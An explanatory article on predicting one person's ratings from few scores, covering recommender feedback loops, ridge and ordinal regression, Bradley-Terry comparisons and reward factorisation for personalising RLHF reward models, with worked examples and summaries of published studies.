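# Predicting one person's ratings from a few scores and using the predictions to choose what they see next

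## How the rating loop works

Many digital services predict what a person will like from a few of that person's earlier judgements, and use the prediction to choose what the person sees next. Recommender systems do this for films, songs, products and news. Developers of language models and image generators do something similar in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a generator on people's judgements of its outputs. The central component in both is a preference model, a function that takes an item and returns a number predicting how much a person, called the rater, will like it. When the items are outputs of an AI system, engineers usually call the function a reward model.

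A reader gives each of ten short essays a score out of five. A model uses those ten scores to predict the reader's scores for a thousand essays the reader has never opened, and the system shows the reader the essay with the highest prediction. The reader scores that essay too, and the system includes the eleventh score the next time it fits the model.

The system collects ratings, fits a model to them, selects what the person sees next, and then collects ratings again. *Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (2020), a survey, divides this cycle into three stages (collection, learning and serving), since the last step repeats the first. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) formalizes the selection step: the model gives every item a relevance score for this user at this moment, and the system displays the k highest-scoring items. In the essay case, k is one.

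Collecting scores again is a separate step in the list because the second collection differs from the first. Somebody chose the first ten essays without knowing the reader, but after that the model's predictions determine which essays get scored. *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* (2022) describes how the data from each round depend on the data from every earlier round. This circular dependence is the feedback loop, and it turns a sample of the reader's opinions into a sample of their opinions about essays the model already favoured.

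### Ratings, comparisons and clicks

A rating is a score for one item, such as four out of five. It takes a single click and places the essay on an absolute scale, which lets a system distinguish a reader who finds everything mediocre from one who finds everything good. But people use the scale differently from one another, and sometimes differently from one day to the next. *The Benefits of Diversity* (Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues, 2026) also points to saturation at the top of the scale. If the reader gives five out of five to three of the ten essays, the scores don't show which of the three is best, and the system's job is to find the best one.

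In a comparison, the rater chooses the better of two items. This can separate two excellent essays, but the rater has to read both. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes training reward models on such relative judgements as the common practice. A comparison doesn't record how good either item is, so the winner may be the less bad of two bad essays. It also doesn't record how much better the winner is. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) give two cases in which nearly everyone would choose the same answer: in one, the rejected answer has an obvious spelling mistake, and in the other, it gives dangerous medical advice. Each choice is recorded as a single win. They prove that no training method using only such wins can always find the model people would most prefer, because the wins don't determine how to weigh a gain on one question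 against a loss on another.

Their remedy was to ask annotators how much they would pay for the better answer. Annotators reported that this slowed each judgement by roughly 6 to 10 percent. On judgements held back from training, a model trained on the amounts predicted them with about 56 percent less squared error than a model trained only on choices. Some advantage is unsurprising, since only the first model had seen any amounts. The payments were also hypothetical. Still, the gap should have been small if choices alone showed how strong people's preferences were.

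Fageot and colleagues treat a rating as a comparison between the item and an imaginary neutral item, whose level the model also learns. This puts ratings and comparisons on one scale. They also find that, for the same total effort, a mixture of the two gives more accurate scores than either alone when the order of the top items matters most and the system focuses its comparison questions on those items.

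Implicit signals are traces of ordinary behaviour, such as clicks, purchases, or the time a reader spends on an essay. They require no extra effort from the rater and are far more numerous than explicit ratings. *Intelligent Algorithm Selection for Recommender Systems* (2025) lists their ambiguities: a click may be an accident, a purchase may be a gift, and a person who never touched an item may never have come across it. The last ambiguity is the most serious for the loop because it leaves the data without clear dislikes. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) notes that the time a user spends on content also depends on what the recommender suggested earlier, even when the user's interests have not changed.

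These signals are sometimes deliberate. According to *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025), users now steer their feeds by adjusting actions that designers once regarded as natural. A reader who scrolls quickly past a tempting headline to avoid seeing more like it is giving something closer to a rating than to a click.

### Why ten scores are too few

Most people do not stop to rate things. Zollo, Siah and colleagues (2025) call the lack of data "perpetual" in *PersonalLLM*, a set of test data for adapting language models to individuals. They expect far less feedback from each user than it takes to adapt a language model. According to *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), current language models require thousands to millions of feedback data points. Pooling ratings from many people can reach such totals, but no single reader will score a thousand essays to get a good recommendation for the next one.

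If the model treats each essay as a separate unknown, ten scores give it no information about the other thousand. It therefore has to describe essays by features they share, such as length, humour or subject, and learn how much each feature affects this reader's scores. The numbers it learns are the rater weights.

Suppose there are only two features, humour and length, and the reader gave a score of four to an essay with one unit of each. Weights of 4 for humour and 0 for length reproduce that score, as do weights of 0 and 4, or 2 and 2. For a second essay with one unit of humour and almost no length, the three sets of weights predict about 4, 0 and 2, and the reader's one score gives no basis for choosing among them. With three hundred features and ten scores, the weights can still move in at least 290 independent directions without changing any of the ten fitted scores, while the predictions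 for unread essays vary widely.

It also matters which ten essays the reader scored. If all ten were solemn, the scores give no evidence of how the reader would rate a humorous essay, and scoring ten more solemn ones would not help.

Something outside the ten scores has to fill the gap, such as other people's ratings or an assumption that most weights are close to zero. According to *One Adapts to Any* (2026), a separate reward model for each user overfits, reproducing the few known answers but failing on new ones, while a single model for everyone misses what is individual. A common compromise is to learn the features from many people and fit only the rater weights to the individual. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) reports that this reduces the number of answers needed per user from thousands to between ten and twenty.

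*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) shows that predictions can suffer when a model has to learn too much from one person's ratings. The researchers gave several models ten comparisons from each of 500 simulated raters, then tested their predictions on new pairs. A model with 32 weights per rater, applied to features learned from other raters, was right about 70 percent of the time. Models that passed each rater's personal numbers through another neural network did poorly, which the researchers attributed to having too many parameters for ten examples. The simulated raters followed simple rules, each consistently liking or disliking 13 measurable properties of a text, so the result doesn't indicate how accurate the model would be for human readers.

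### One estimation problem in two fields

Recommender systems and reward modelling use different terms but estimate the same quantity. *Offline Clustering of Preference Learning with Active-data Augmentation* (Liu, Ghaffari and colleagues, 2025) describes both with a single model. In a given context, a person chooses between two candidates. In RLHF, the context is a prompt and the candidates are responses. In a recommender, the context may be the time of day or the product category, and the candidates are items. A function common to all users turns each candidate into a list of features, and the model calculates how much the person likes a candidate by multiplying each feature by that person's rater weight for it and adding the results. In a language model, the features can come from every layer of the network except the last, and the rater weights then act as a personal last layer. Both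 fields estimate these weights from a short record of the person's choices.

Recommenders and reward models differ at the selection step. A recommender usually picks from a catalogue of existing essays. A reward model scores a generator's output, either to choose among several drafts or to train the generator towards higher scores. Zollo and colleagues stress that the space of possible responses is far too large to explore through one user's interactions. A generator can also produce essays unlike any the reader has scored, for which the fitted weights have the least supporting evidence.

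Some systems now combine a language model with a conventional recommender. *What Gets Hacked in a Collaborative Reward for LLM Recommenders* (2026) studies one in which the language model recommends by generating the identifier of the next catalogue item. The conventional recommender, trained on many users' histories, scores each suggestion, and that score is used directly as the reward for training the language model.

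### What can change in the rater

The loop can also change the reader, whose likes we have so far treated as fixed. It can change the scores they report, their beliefs about items they haven't seen, what they consume, and their taste. Each of these changes needs a different measurement.

Showing readers a predicted rating can change the rating they give. A reader who would have given an essay a three might enter a four after seeing "predicted for you: 4.5" beside it. Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2013) tested this effect in three laboratory experiments in *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?* In the first two, participants watched television programmes and rated them immediately afterwards. Their ratings moved towards the one the system displayed, in proportion to how far the researchers had shifted it. The effect also depended on how reliable the system seemed.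 Although the paper's title refers to preferences, these two experiments measured ratings given just after viewing. They did not test whether the displayed ratings affected later choices between programmes when no prediction was shown.

A recommendation can change what a reader expects of an item before they read it. Someone who assumes that essays on beekeeping are dull may expect to enjoy one after the system recommends it. Aridor, Kluver and colleagues (2022), in *The Economics of Recommender Systems*, measured users' expectations on MovieLens, a non-commercial film-recommendation site, by asking them about films they had not seen. When users were very unsure about a film, a recommendation reduced their uncertainty and moved their expectation towards the site's prediction.

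Consumption is what the person reads or watches, and it can rise just because an item came to mind. The same experiment separated this effect from the influence of the recommendation itself. Users watched about 1.2 percent of the films in a group that the site withheld from recommendation. Asking users about a film raised that figure by 0.2 percentage points, and recommending the film raised it by 1.8 points. A recommendation therefore does much more than remind people that a film exists. Counts of films watched cannot show whether anyone's liking for a kind of film changed.

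Taste here means how much the rater likes a kind of item over the long run. *Tasteply* (Choi and Lee, 2026) distinguishes stable preferences, which persist across contexts, from situational ones, which appear only in certain contexts. A reader who wants light essays on a Friday evening and serious ones on Monday has the same taste on both days. Pagan and colleagues describe a lasting change, in which a recommender promotes political news with a certain slant and the reader's opinion on the issue shifts. To detect such a shift, a study would need to measure the reader's liking before and well after the exposure, with the predictions hidden. It would also need to estimate how the reader's taste would have developed without the exposure, the baseline that *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) proposes. Ordinary reward modelling doesn't account for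 this kind of change. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) explains that it usually assumes a stable target and treats disagreement among raters as noise around it.

A reader may try a first essay on beekeeping and find it delightful. *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried* (2026) models this as discovery, in which experience corrects the reader's mistaken belief about a liking that was already there. An increase in beekeeping reading between January and June could come from a better position on the page, a corrected belief, or a real change in what the reader enjoys. Studies that count clicks or hours cannot distinguish these causes, though people often cite such studies as evidence about taste.

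### When only the model changes

A fifth change happens entirely outside the rater. Suppose one of the ten essays was a poor piece about gardening and the reader gave it a two. The model lowers its predictions for gardening essays and the system stops showing them, even though the reader likes gardening as much as ever. With no new scores for gardening essays, the predictions stay too low. The errors that remain are mostly underestimates. When the model overrates an essay, the system shows it and the reader's low score corrects the model, but when the model underrates an essay, the reader never sees it to score it.

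*Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2019) uses "echo chamber" only for a user's interest growing stronger or weaker through repeated exposure, and "filter bubble" only for the system's narrow choice of what to show. Everyday usage and many studies don't keep the two terms separate.

*Related Pins at Pinterest* (2017) describes the second process occurring by itself at Pinterest, the image-sharing site. After some months, the training data covered only images that the existing model had ranked highly, and a new model with the same features and fresher data could not beat the old one. Engineers then set aside a small share of traffic for random selections. Models trained on this much smaller dataset performed better than models trained on the biased data. Since the company changed how it gathered data but did not change its users' interests, the fault was most likely in the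 model's estimate of those interests.

Attribution is harder outside such cases. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) argues that, once a system retrains on its own results, an observer can hardly tell whether it has learned about its users, whether the users have changed, or whether it has taught them to behave in ways that raise its score. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, faced this problem in a randomised experiment on a short-video platform. The platform temporarily promoted clips of celebrities urging people to go to bed, and late-night use rose by 14.75 percent. Overall use stayed higher for weeks after the promotion ended. They argue that the recommender had been showing some users too little celebrity content to learn that they liked it, and that the campaign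 supplied the missing data. The clips may instead have made people fonder of celebrities. To separate the two explanations, they compare shifts between content categories and between users who had seen much or little of such content before. This evidence is indirect, because nobody measured how much users liked the content.

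## Fitting a model to one person's own ratings

The simplest preference model uses only the rater's own scores. It starts from the rater's average and adds or subtracts an amount for each feature of the item:

predicted score = average + (weight 1 × feature 1) + (weight 2 × feature 2) + …

The average reflects how generous the rater is, and the weights reflect what they like. Ordinary least squares fits the model by choosing the weights that minimise the sum of squared differences between predicted and actual ratings. When features outnumber ratings, many sets of weights give the same minimum, so least squares has no unique solution.

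Ridge regression breaks the tie by adding a penalty. It minimises the squared error plus λ times the sum of the squared weights, where λ (lambda) is a number the engineer chooses. Large weights now cost something, so the method uses them only when they improve the fit enough. The textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) gives the solution as a single formula:

w = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹ Xᵀy

Here X has one row of features for each rated item, y lists the ratings minus the average, and I is the identity matrix. For any λ above zero, the formula has exactly one answer, even when the ordinary least-squares formula has none.

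### The penalty as a prior belief

The ridge penalty follows from two assumptions about the rater. The first is that each rating equals the rater's true expected score plus random noise from a bell curve with variance σ². The second is a prior, a belief held before any ratings arrive, that each weight comes from a bell curve centred on zero with variance ω². Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of the ratings given the weights by the prior probability of the weights. Taking logarithms turns the two bell curves into two sums of squares, and the most probable weights are the ridge solution with λ = σ²/ω². The lecture notes *Bayesian Gaussian / Linear Models* derive this result.

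So the penalty should be larger for an erratic rater and smaller for one with strong tastes. *The limits of interpretability in multiple linear regression* (2026) shows that ordinary least squares is the special case with a flat prior. Under that prior, a weight of a thousand is as plausible as a weight of one before any ratings are seen, which few people would believe about a reader's liking for short essays.

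The prior also determines the prediction where the ratings provide no evidence. If a reader has scored only solemn essays, the penalty keeps the humour weight close to zero, so the model predicts roughly the same score for a funny essay as for a solemn one, with a wide margin of error.

### A worked example

Suppose a reader's average is fixed at 3 and essays have two features: length (+1 for short, −1 for long) and style (+1 for technical, −1 for popular). The reader gives a short technical essay 5, a short popular essay 3 and a long technical essay 4. The model fits its weights to these ratings minus the average, which are 2, 0 and 1.

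Setting the slopes of the squared error to zero gives two equations:

3 × length weight − style weight = 1

3 × style weight − length weight = 3

Their solution is a weight of 0.75 for length and 1.25 for style. If the noise variance and the prior variance are both 1, then λ is 1. The penalty changes each 3 to a 4, and the weights shrink to 7/15 (0.47) for length and 13/15 (0.87) for style.

| Essay | Rating | Least squares | Ridge | Standard deviation of the expected score (ridge) |
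|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, technical | 5 | 5.0 | 4.33 | 0.82 |
| Short, popular | 3 | 2.5 | 2.60 | 0.63 |
| Long, technical | 4 | 3.5 | 3.40 | 0.63 |
| Long, popular | none | 1.0 | 1.67 | 0.82 |

The reader has never seen a long popular essay. Least squares predicts a rating of 1.0 for one, the bottom of the scale, from the reader's ratings of three other essays. Ridge regression predicts 1.67, closer to the average.

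The Bayesian reading also gives the uncertainty in the last column. *Regression*, a textbook chapter on Gaussian processes, derives the variance of an item's expected score by multiplying the covariance matrix of the weights, given the ratings so far, on both sides by the item's features. For the long popular essay, the variance is 10/15, which gives a standard deviation of 0.82, down from 1.41 before any ratings. The standard deviation for an actual rating is 1.29, because it also includes the noise.

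The short technical essay has the same 0.82, although the reader did rate it. In this model, every feature of the short technical essay is the negative of the long popular one's, so whatever the system learns about one applies in reverse to the other. No pair of weights can represent a reader who loves both kinds of essay, because a prediction above the average for one forces a prediction equally far below it for the other. The 0.82 doesn't account for that possibility. A third feature for the combination of length and style would allow for it, but the system would then have another weight to learn.

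### Where the features come from

Real systems usually describe each item with an embedding instead of hand-made labels. An embedding is a list of hundreds of numbers that a neural network computes from a text or image so that similar items get similar lists. The network stays fixed, and the ridge regression fits one weight for each number.

*Undertone* (Jadhav, Beriwala and Kim, 2026) fitted a separate ridge regression to each of 200 people's ratings of photographs, using only that person's ratings. The inputs were 390 numbers per picture, taken from six vision-language models (which accept images and text) and three image encoders. The paper then measured the rank correlation between each person's predicted and actual ratings of 50 other photographs, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The correlation was 0.33 with ten ratings and 0.61 with a hundred. Asking the six vision-language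 models to score each photograph, with no information about the person, gave 0.60, so the personal model needed about a hundred ratings to match them. On artworks, where tastes differ more, the scores made without personal information reached only 0.28. Fitting to ten of a person's ratings did about as well, and fitting to a hundred reached 0.55.

The fitted weights can only use information that the embedding contains. In *What Do Vision-Language Models Encode for Personalized Image Aesthetics Assessment?*, Ryu and Yanaka (2026) tested which properties of a photograph a linear formula could recover from the internal numbers of vision-language models. The best correlations were 0.73 for overall quality and 0.70 for vivid colour, but 0.29 for the rule of thirds (a composition guideline) and 0.19 for motion blur. Someone who cares mainly about composition would be hard to model with these features,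 however many photographs they rated.

Older text methods can predict preferences better than neural embeddings. *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026) compared ways of predicting, from text descriptions, which machine-learning models the users of a sharing site would like. On 354 held-out models, TF-IDF, a decades-old method that counts words and gives rare ones more weight, scored 0.32, while two neural embeddings scored 0.24 and 0.13. Exact names may matter more than general meaning in these descriptions.

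Another option is to use named features, so that a person can read what each weight refers to. In *AI Outperforms Humans in Personalized Image Aesthetics Assessment* (2026), a language model proposes the features and scores each image on them from 0 to 4. The system then adds features one at a time, choosing whichever most reduces the prediction error, which leaves fewer weights to estimate.

### Generous and strict raters

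The worked example assumed the reader's average was 3, but the three ratings average 4. If the system instead estimates the average without penalizing it, as the formula in *Bayesian Gaussian / Linear Models* does, the baseline rises to 3.71, the weights fall to 0.23 and 0.63, and the prediction for the long popular essay rises from 1.67 to 2.86. The assumption about the average changed this prediction more than the penalty did. Three ratings are too few to distinguish a generous reader from one who happened to get three good essays.

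A compromise is to penalise the person's average as well, but shrink it towards a typical rater's level. *You Know What You Will Like* (2026) does this for members of the film site MovieLens. It predicts a rating by adding an overall mean, an adjustment for the member, an adjustment for the film, and the member's weights times the film's features. The features and film adjustments come from 33 million ratings by many people, but a ridge regression refits the member's adjustment and weights to their own ratings. The penalty on the member's adjustment is 10. If we ignore the feature weights, a member whose first ten ratings average one star above expectation therefore gets an adjustment of half a star, which would rise to nine tenths after ninety such ratings.

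The refitted model had a typical error (root mean squared error) of 0.759 stars, compared with 0.841 for a baseline with only the member and film adjustments. Most of the predictability therefore came from knowing how generously each member rates and how good each film is, and the personal weights reduced the baseline's error by about a tenth. Without refitting the member's numbers to their latest ratings, the error was 0.911, worse than the baseline.

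Adding half a star to every prediction for one reader leaves their ranking unchanged, so how generously a person rates matters less for choosing what to show them than for predicting their scores. Accounting for generosity can still make a model look better in tests than it is. If Ana scores high and Ben scores low, a model based only on that difference will correlate well with their pooled ratings, even though it has no information about what either of them likes. Ryu and Yanaka found that shifting all of a person's predictions by the same amount could raise the pooled correlations that earlier work reported, so they computed the correlation for each person separately and then averaged the results.

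### Ratings as ordered categories

Ridge regression treats a rating as a quantity, so a step from 2 to 3 counts the same as a step from 4 to 5, even though a reader may give threes freely and reserve fives for a few essays a year. It can also predict a 5.8 on a scale that stops at 5.

An ordinal model allows the steps between ratings to differ in size. In this model, the reader has a hidden continuous score for each essay, made of the same weighted features plus noise, and four thresholds divide the scale into five ratings. The probability of a 2 is the probability that the hidden score falls between the first and second thresholds. If the thresholds are 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5, the predicted hidden score is 1.67, and the noise follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the model gives about a 43 percent chance of a 1, 36 percent of a 2, 17 percent of a 3 and 3 percent of a 4.

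In this model, a strict reader has higher thresholds, and a reader who rarely gives the top mark has an especially high last threshold. Two essays can both get a 5 and still have different hidden scores. But a 5 shows only that the hidden score passed the last threshold, so any difference between the two essays has to be estimated from their features, using the reader's other ratings.

The extra flexibility requires estimating up to four more numbers per reader, which is a lot from ten ratings. If a reader has never given a 1, the data place no lower limit on the first threshold, so it needs its own prior. The hidden scale also has no natural zero, because adding 2 to every hidden score and every threshold leaves all the probabilities unchanged. The engineer therefore has to fix either the average or one threshold by convention.

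### Comparisons and the Bradley-Terry model

For comparisons, the usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model. Every item has a score, and the probability that the rater prefers A to B depends only on the difference between the two:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If two items have equal scores, the model gives each a 50 percent chance of being chosen. A lead of 1 raises the higher-scoring item's chance to 73 percent, and a lead of 3 raises it to 95 percent. The loss for one comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the item the rater chose. The loss is 0.05 if the chosen item led by 3, 0.69 if the scores were equal, and 1.31 if the chosen item trailed by 1. Fitting the model means finding the scores that minimise the total loss.

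When the scores are weighted sums of features, the formula depends only on the differences between the two items' features. The reader's average cancels, so how generously they rate has no effect. Any feature the items share also cancels, so a choice between a short technical essay and a short popular one gives information about the reader's taste in style but not in length.

Comparisons need a prior as much as ratings do. Suppose the reader makes that one choice and prefers the technical essay. The two differ by 2 on the style feature. Without a prior, the loss keeps falling as the style weight grows, so the best weight is infinite. With a prior variance of 1, the best weight is about 0.52, and the model gives a 74 percent chance that the reader would make the same choice again. Even with many comparisons, weights fitted without a prior grow without limit whenever some set of weights reproduces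 every choice, which is common when features outnumber answers.

The model also assumes that one number per item is enough to represent a reader's preferences. If a reader prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores can match all three preferences, so the model can only treat the cycle as noise.

### Scores that don't compare across prompts

In reward modelling, the two items in a comparison are normally responses to the same prompt, the request a user gave the language model, so the comparisons don't fully determine the scores. Xu, Wei and colleagues (2026) point out in *PerSPL* that adding the same amount to every score under one prompt changes neither the predicted probabilities nor the loss. This amount can differ between prompts and between users.

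Their example has two prompts. Under the first, the preferred response scores 101 and the rejected one 100. Under the second, the scores are 1 and 0. The model gets both comparisons right, yet the rejected response to the first prompt scores 99 points above the preferred response to the second. Xu and colleagues measure accuracy within pairs and across prompts separately. Within-pair accuracy, the usual held-out accuracy, is the share of comparisons in which the preferred response scores higher than the rejected one. Cross-prompt accuracy is how often a preferred response scores higher than a rejected one when the two are drawn independently from the set of comparisons. In the example, cross-prompt accuracy is 75 percent, but within-pair accuracy is 100 percent and so doesn't reveal the problem.

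The offset doesn't affect which of several drafts a system picks for one prompt, because it cancels. It matters when a system applies one cut-off to all prompts, for example to show a draft only if its score is high enough. A recommender has the same problem if its readers only ever compare gardening essays with gardening essays and political essays with political ones. Their answers can be used to rank the essays within each topic, but not to work out which topic a reader prefers.

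Xu and colleagues ran into the problem while trying to use responses that nobody had compared. Their system labels such a response as liked or disliked by a particular user if the model is confident enough, and trains on these labels. To make the scores comparable, they add a penalty that pulls the average score of each pair towards zero, which turns both pairs in the example into 0.5 and −0.5. They prove that the cross-prompt loss exceeds the within-pair loss by at most a quarter of the variance of the pair averages, so making the averages more similar limits the difference between the two losses.

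They tested the parts separately on two datasets, one of real annotators' choices between summaries and one of simulated users built from human ratings. For users whose comparisons were in the training data, training on the extra labels lowered held-out accuracy by 2.9 to 6.5 percentage points without the centring penalty and raised it by 0.5 to 1.8 points with the penalty. Centring alone changed accuracy by at most 0.1 points, so the scores ranked pairs about equally well before and after it. However, only the centred scores worked with a common cut-off.

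Comparisons within a prompt don't show how good the pair is overall, so centring sets that level by convention. If one prompt drew two excellent responses and another drew two terrible ones, the penalty places both pairs at the same level. The cross-prompt measure has the same problem, because it counts the better of two terrible responses as one that should outscore the worse of two excellent ones. Only absolute judgements, such as a few ratings alongside the comparisons, can show that both responses in a pair were bad.

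### A per-person model in daily use

*Scholar Inbox* (Flicke, Angrabeit and colleagues, 2025) describes a website that recommends new research papers by fitting a separate model to each user. A neural network called GTE-large turns each paper's title and abstract into 1,024 numbers, which the system compresses to 256. Users mark papers with a thumbs up or down. From each user's ratings, the system fits a ridge-penalized logistic regression that predicts the probability of a thumbs up from a weighted sum of the 256 numbers. The recommendations depend only on the papers' content and the user's own ratings, not on the papers' popularity.

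Users have on average 78 positive ratings, fewer than the number of features. For negatives, the system adds 5,000 random papers the user has never interacted with. Most are from distant fields, so treating them as negatives is usually safe, though some would have interested the user. In the standard setting, each explicit thumbs down counts four times as much as a random paper, but a user's 50 thumbs down would still make up only about 4 percent of the total weight on negatives. The model learns to recognize the user's field from the random papers, and to distinguish between papers within that field from the explicit ratings.

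The best penalty strength depends on the goal. Flicke and colleagues found that the model needed a penalty about ten times stronger to best separate liked papers from random ones than to best separate them from disliked ones. They chose a setting in between. Giving explicit thumbs down more influence raised the share of disliked papers that the model correctly rejected from 68 to 78 percent, but made it worse at ranking liked papers against random ones. They accepted the worse ranking so that users could see their thumbs down take effect.

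A new user has no ratings, so the site first asks them to add their own publications or those of related authors, or to pick papers from a zoomable map of three million papers. It then shows them more papers to rate, favouring those near or above the line between predicted likes and dislikes, and refits the model after each rating. A researcher's own publication list is a far better starting point than most services could get, because it is a long record of interests shown through their work, and they can supply it without effort.

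The team evaluated the models using 800,000 ratings from more than 14,000 users. The neural embedding's balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of liked and disliked papers classified correctly, was 78.3 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The older TF-IDF features reached 75.7 percent. TF-IDF with 10,000 features was better at ranking each liked paper above random ones, scoring 88.7 on a 100-point measure against the neural embedding's 85.8. The team kept the neural embedding because it trusted users' explicit dislikes more than randomly drawn papers as negative examples.

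These ratings are real judgements by people using the product, which most tests of personal models lack. But users mostly rate what the site shows them, so the figures mostly measure accuracy on papers that an earlier version of the model had already ranked highly. The site also displays its predicted relevance for each paper, as a number from −100 to 100 and a background colour. Adomavicius and colleagues found that people's ratings shift towards the predictions they see. This effect could account for some of the measured agreement, but Flicke and colleagues did not test for it.

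A survey of 1,233 users found high satisfaction, and 8,000 of the 23,000 registered users had been active in the previous 30 days. Neither figure has a comparison group that received an unpersonalised list, and people who dislike a service rarely stay to answer its survey. The most common complaint was that users couldn't keep separate research interests apart. The model uses one set of weights for each user, so a biologist who also follows robotics gets a single ranking that mixes the two.

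### Interests that move

Every model so far gives a rating from two years ago the same weight as one from yesterday, which is right only if the person's taste doesn't change. The simplest fix is to give old ratings less weight, but this quickly discards evidence. If each new rating cuts the weight of all earlier ones by 10 percent, the model never has more than ten ratings' worth of evidence, no matter how many ratings the person gives.

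*PaperFlow* (Wang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) takes a more cautious approach to the same task of ranking each day's new papers. The system keeps topic weights for each user and limits how far any weight can move in a day, so that one stray click can't change the recommendations much. It also tracks whether the user's interests are stable, possibly changing, changing or settled again. A new topic must appear on two consecutive days and make up at least 30 percent of the user's recent selections before the system treats it as a real shift. It then raises the new topic's weight and gradually lowers those of the old ones. The researchers set by hand both these thresholds and the weights that combine topic match, authors and paper quality into a score, whereas Scholar Inbox estimates its weights from the user's ratings.

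Wang and colleagues tested PaperFlow on 24 simulated researchers over 50 days, when it could show 20 of about 415 new papers each day. On a combined measure of relevance, PaperFlow scored 55.3 out of 100 and Scholar Inbox's method scored 46.3, but a version of PaperFlow whose user profile never changed scored 57.8. The full system better matched the papers the simulated users later selected, scoring 70.9 against 69.6 for the fixed profile and 33.5 for Scholar Inbox's method. After a programmed change of interest, it also showed more papers on the new topic and fewer on the old one. Wang and colleagues see a trade-off between relevance to stable interests and responsiveness to new ones.

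The selection results are weaker evidence than they appear, because the simulated users choose papers based partly on the rank and label the system gave each one. A system's score therefore partly reflects its own influence on those choices. This probably inflates the gap with Scholar Inbox, whose rankings did not influence the choices. The comparison with the fixed profile is less affected because the two versions share most of their components, and the advantage there is only 1.3 points.

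A small trial with real people had results in the same direction as the simulated selections. Five graduate students used the system for five to seven rounds each. They chose to read 34 percent of the papers PaperFlow showed them, compared with 27 percent when the profile was fixed and 18 percent from a standard daily email. With five participants, one or two enthusiastic readers could account for the difference between the first two figures, and a week or so is a short time for research interests to change.

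## Using other people's ratings to fill the gaps

A regression on one reader's ten ratings relies on its prior for almost everything, and a prior centred on zero has no information about how people's tastes differ. Earlier raters' scores provide that information. If people turn out to differ mainly in a few respects, the system only has to estimate the new reader's position on each.

Matrix factorisation, which recommender systems adopted in the 2000s, finds these respects from the ratings alone. The ratings form a table with one row for each rater and one column for each item, and most of its cells are empty. The method gives every rater and every item a short list of K numbers. To predict a rating, it multiplies the rater's first number by the item's first number, the second by the second, and so on, and adds the products. It chooses the lists together so that the predictions match the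 known ratings, then uses them to fill the empty cells. A table of 1,000 raters and 1,000 essays has a million cells, but with K = 5 the lists contain only 10,000 numbers.

In this example K is 2, the brackets show each list, and the ratings are relative to each rater's own average:

| | Essay A (1, 0) | Essay B (0, 1) | Essay C (1, 1) | Essay D (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carla (1, 0) | +1 | 0 | +1 | +1 |
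| Omar (0, 1) | 0 | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| Priya (1, −1) | +1 | −1 | 0 (predicted) | +2 (predicted) |

Priya is new and has rated only essays A and B. Those two ratings determine both of her numbers, because the essays' lists are already known from other people's ratings. The model then predicts that essay D will be her favourite, although neither Carla nor Omar rated it that highly.

### The same model for generated text

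Reward factorisation applies this idea to the outputs of AI systems. It gives each rater a score for a response r by adding up base reward functions φ, which all raters share, multiplied by that rater's weights w:

score(r) = w₁φ₁(r) + w₂φ₂(r) + … + w_Kφ_K(r)

The rater weights correspond to Priya's two numbers, and the base reward functions correspond to an essay's. A film site can store a list of numbers for each film, but when the items are texts, a function has to calculate the K numbers from the text itself, as *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) describes. A language model with a vocabulary of 32,000 word pieces and room for 2,048 of them can produce so many different texts that their count has more than 9,000 digits, and almost none of them has ever been rated.

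In the version that Bose and colleagues tested, an existing reward model turns each prompt and response into 4,096 numbers, and a learned matrix converts these into K base scores. Training adjusts the matrix and the earlier raters' weights together, using the Bradley-Terry loss. It divides each rater's loss by the number of comparisons they made, so that prolific raters don't dominate. For a new rater, the matrix stays fixed, and the system estimates K weights instead of 4,096.

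The base reward functions are unlabeled, and the data don't determine them uniquely. Doubling a base function and halving everyone's weight on it leaves every prediction unchanged, as do many ways of mixing the functions and adjusting the weights to compensate. Shenfeld and colleagues interpreted their functions afterwards by giving GPT-4 the responses that scored highest and lowest on each function and asking for a label. The labels included "Informal vs. Formal" and resembled the traits the researchers had used to create their simulated raters. With real raters, there is no such list to check the labels against.

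### Finding a new rater's weights

*PAL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes each rater as a blend of K prototypes, typical tastes that the system learns from earlier raters. A reader might be 70 percent one prototype and 30 percent another. The weights can't be negative and must add up to one. Before the reader has answered anything, the system can use the average blend of all earlier raters.

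One version of PAL gives each rater an ideal point, the location of their perfect response, and predicts that they will prefer responses closer to it. This allows for tastes that a weighted sum of features would miss. A reader who likes essays of about 800 words would find both 300 words and 3,000 words worse, but a single weight on length can only make longer essays always better or always worse. Suppose x is an essay's length and a is the reader's ideal length. The reader's liking for the essay is −(x − a)², which expands to −x² + 2ax − a². The last term is the same for every essay, so it cancels when we compare two essays for the same reader. This leaves −x², which is the same for all readers, plus x times a personal weight, 2a. With one feature, the ideal-point model is therefore a reward factorisation in which one of the weights is the same for everybody.

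Chen and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the prediction error for new raters, using a simplified linear version of their model. One part of the limit grows with √(K/m), where K is the number of prototypes and m is the number of comparisons the new rater has made, so twice as many prototypes require twice as many comparisons for the same guarantee. The other part depends on how well the earlier raters' data determine what everyone shares. It is small only when the number of earlier raters is large compared with the square of the embedding's length, which means well over a million raters if each response is represented by 1,000 numbers. PRISM, a dataset of real people's judgements of chatbot answers that most of these researchers use, has about 1,500 participants. The proof therefore shows why sharing should reduce the number of comparisons needed, but there is no guarantee for datasets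 of the size that researchers have.

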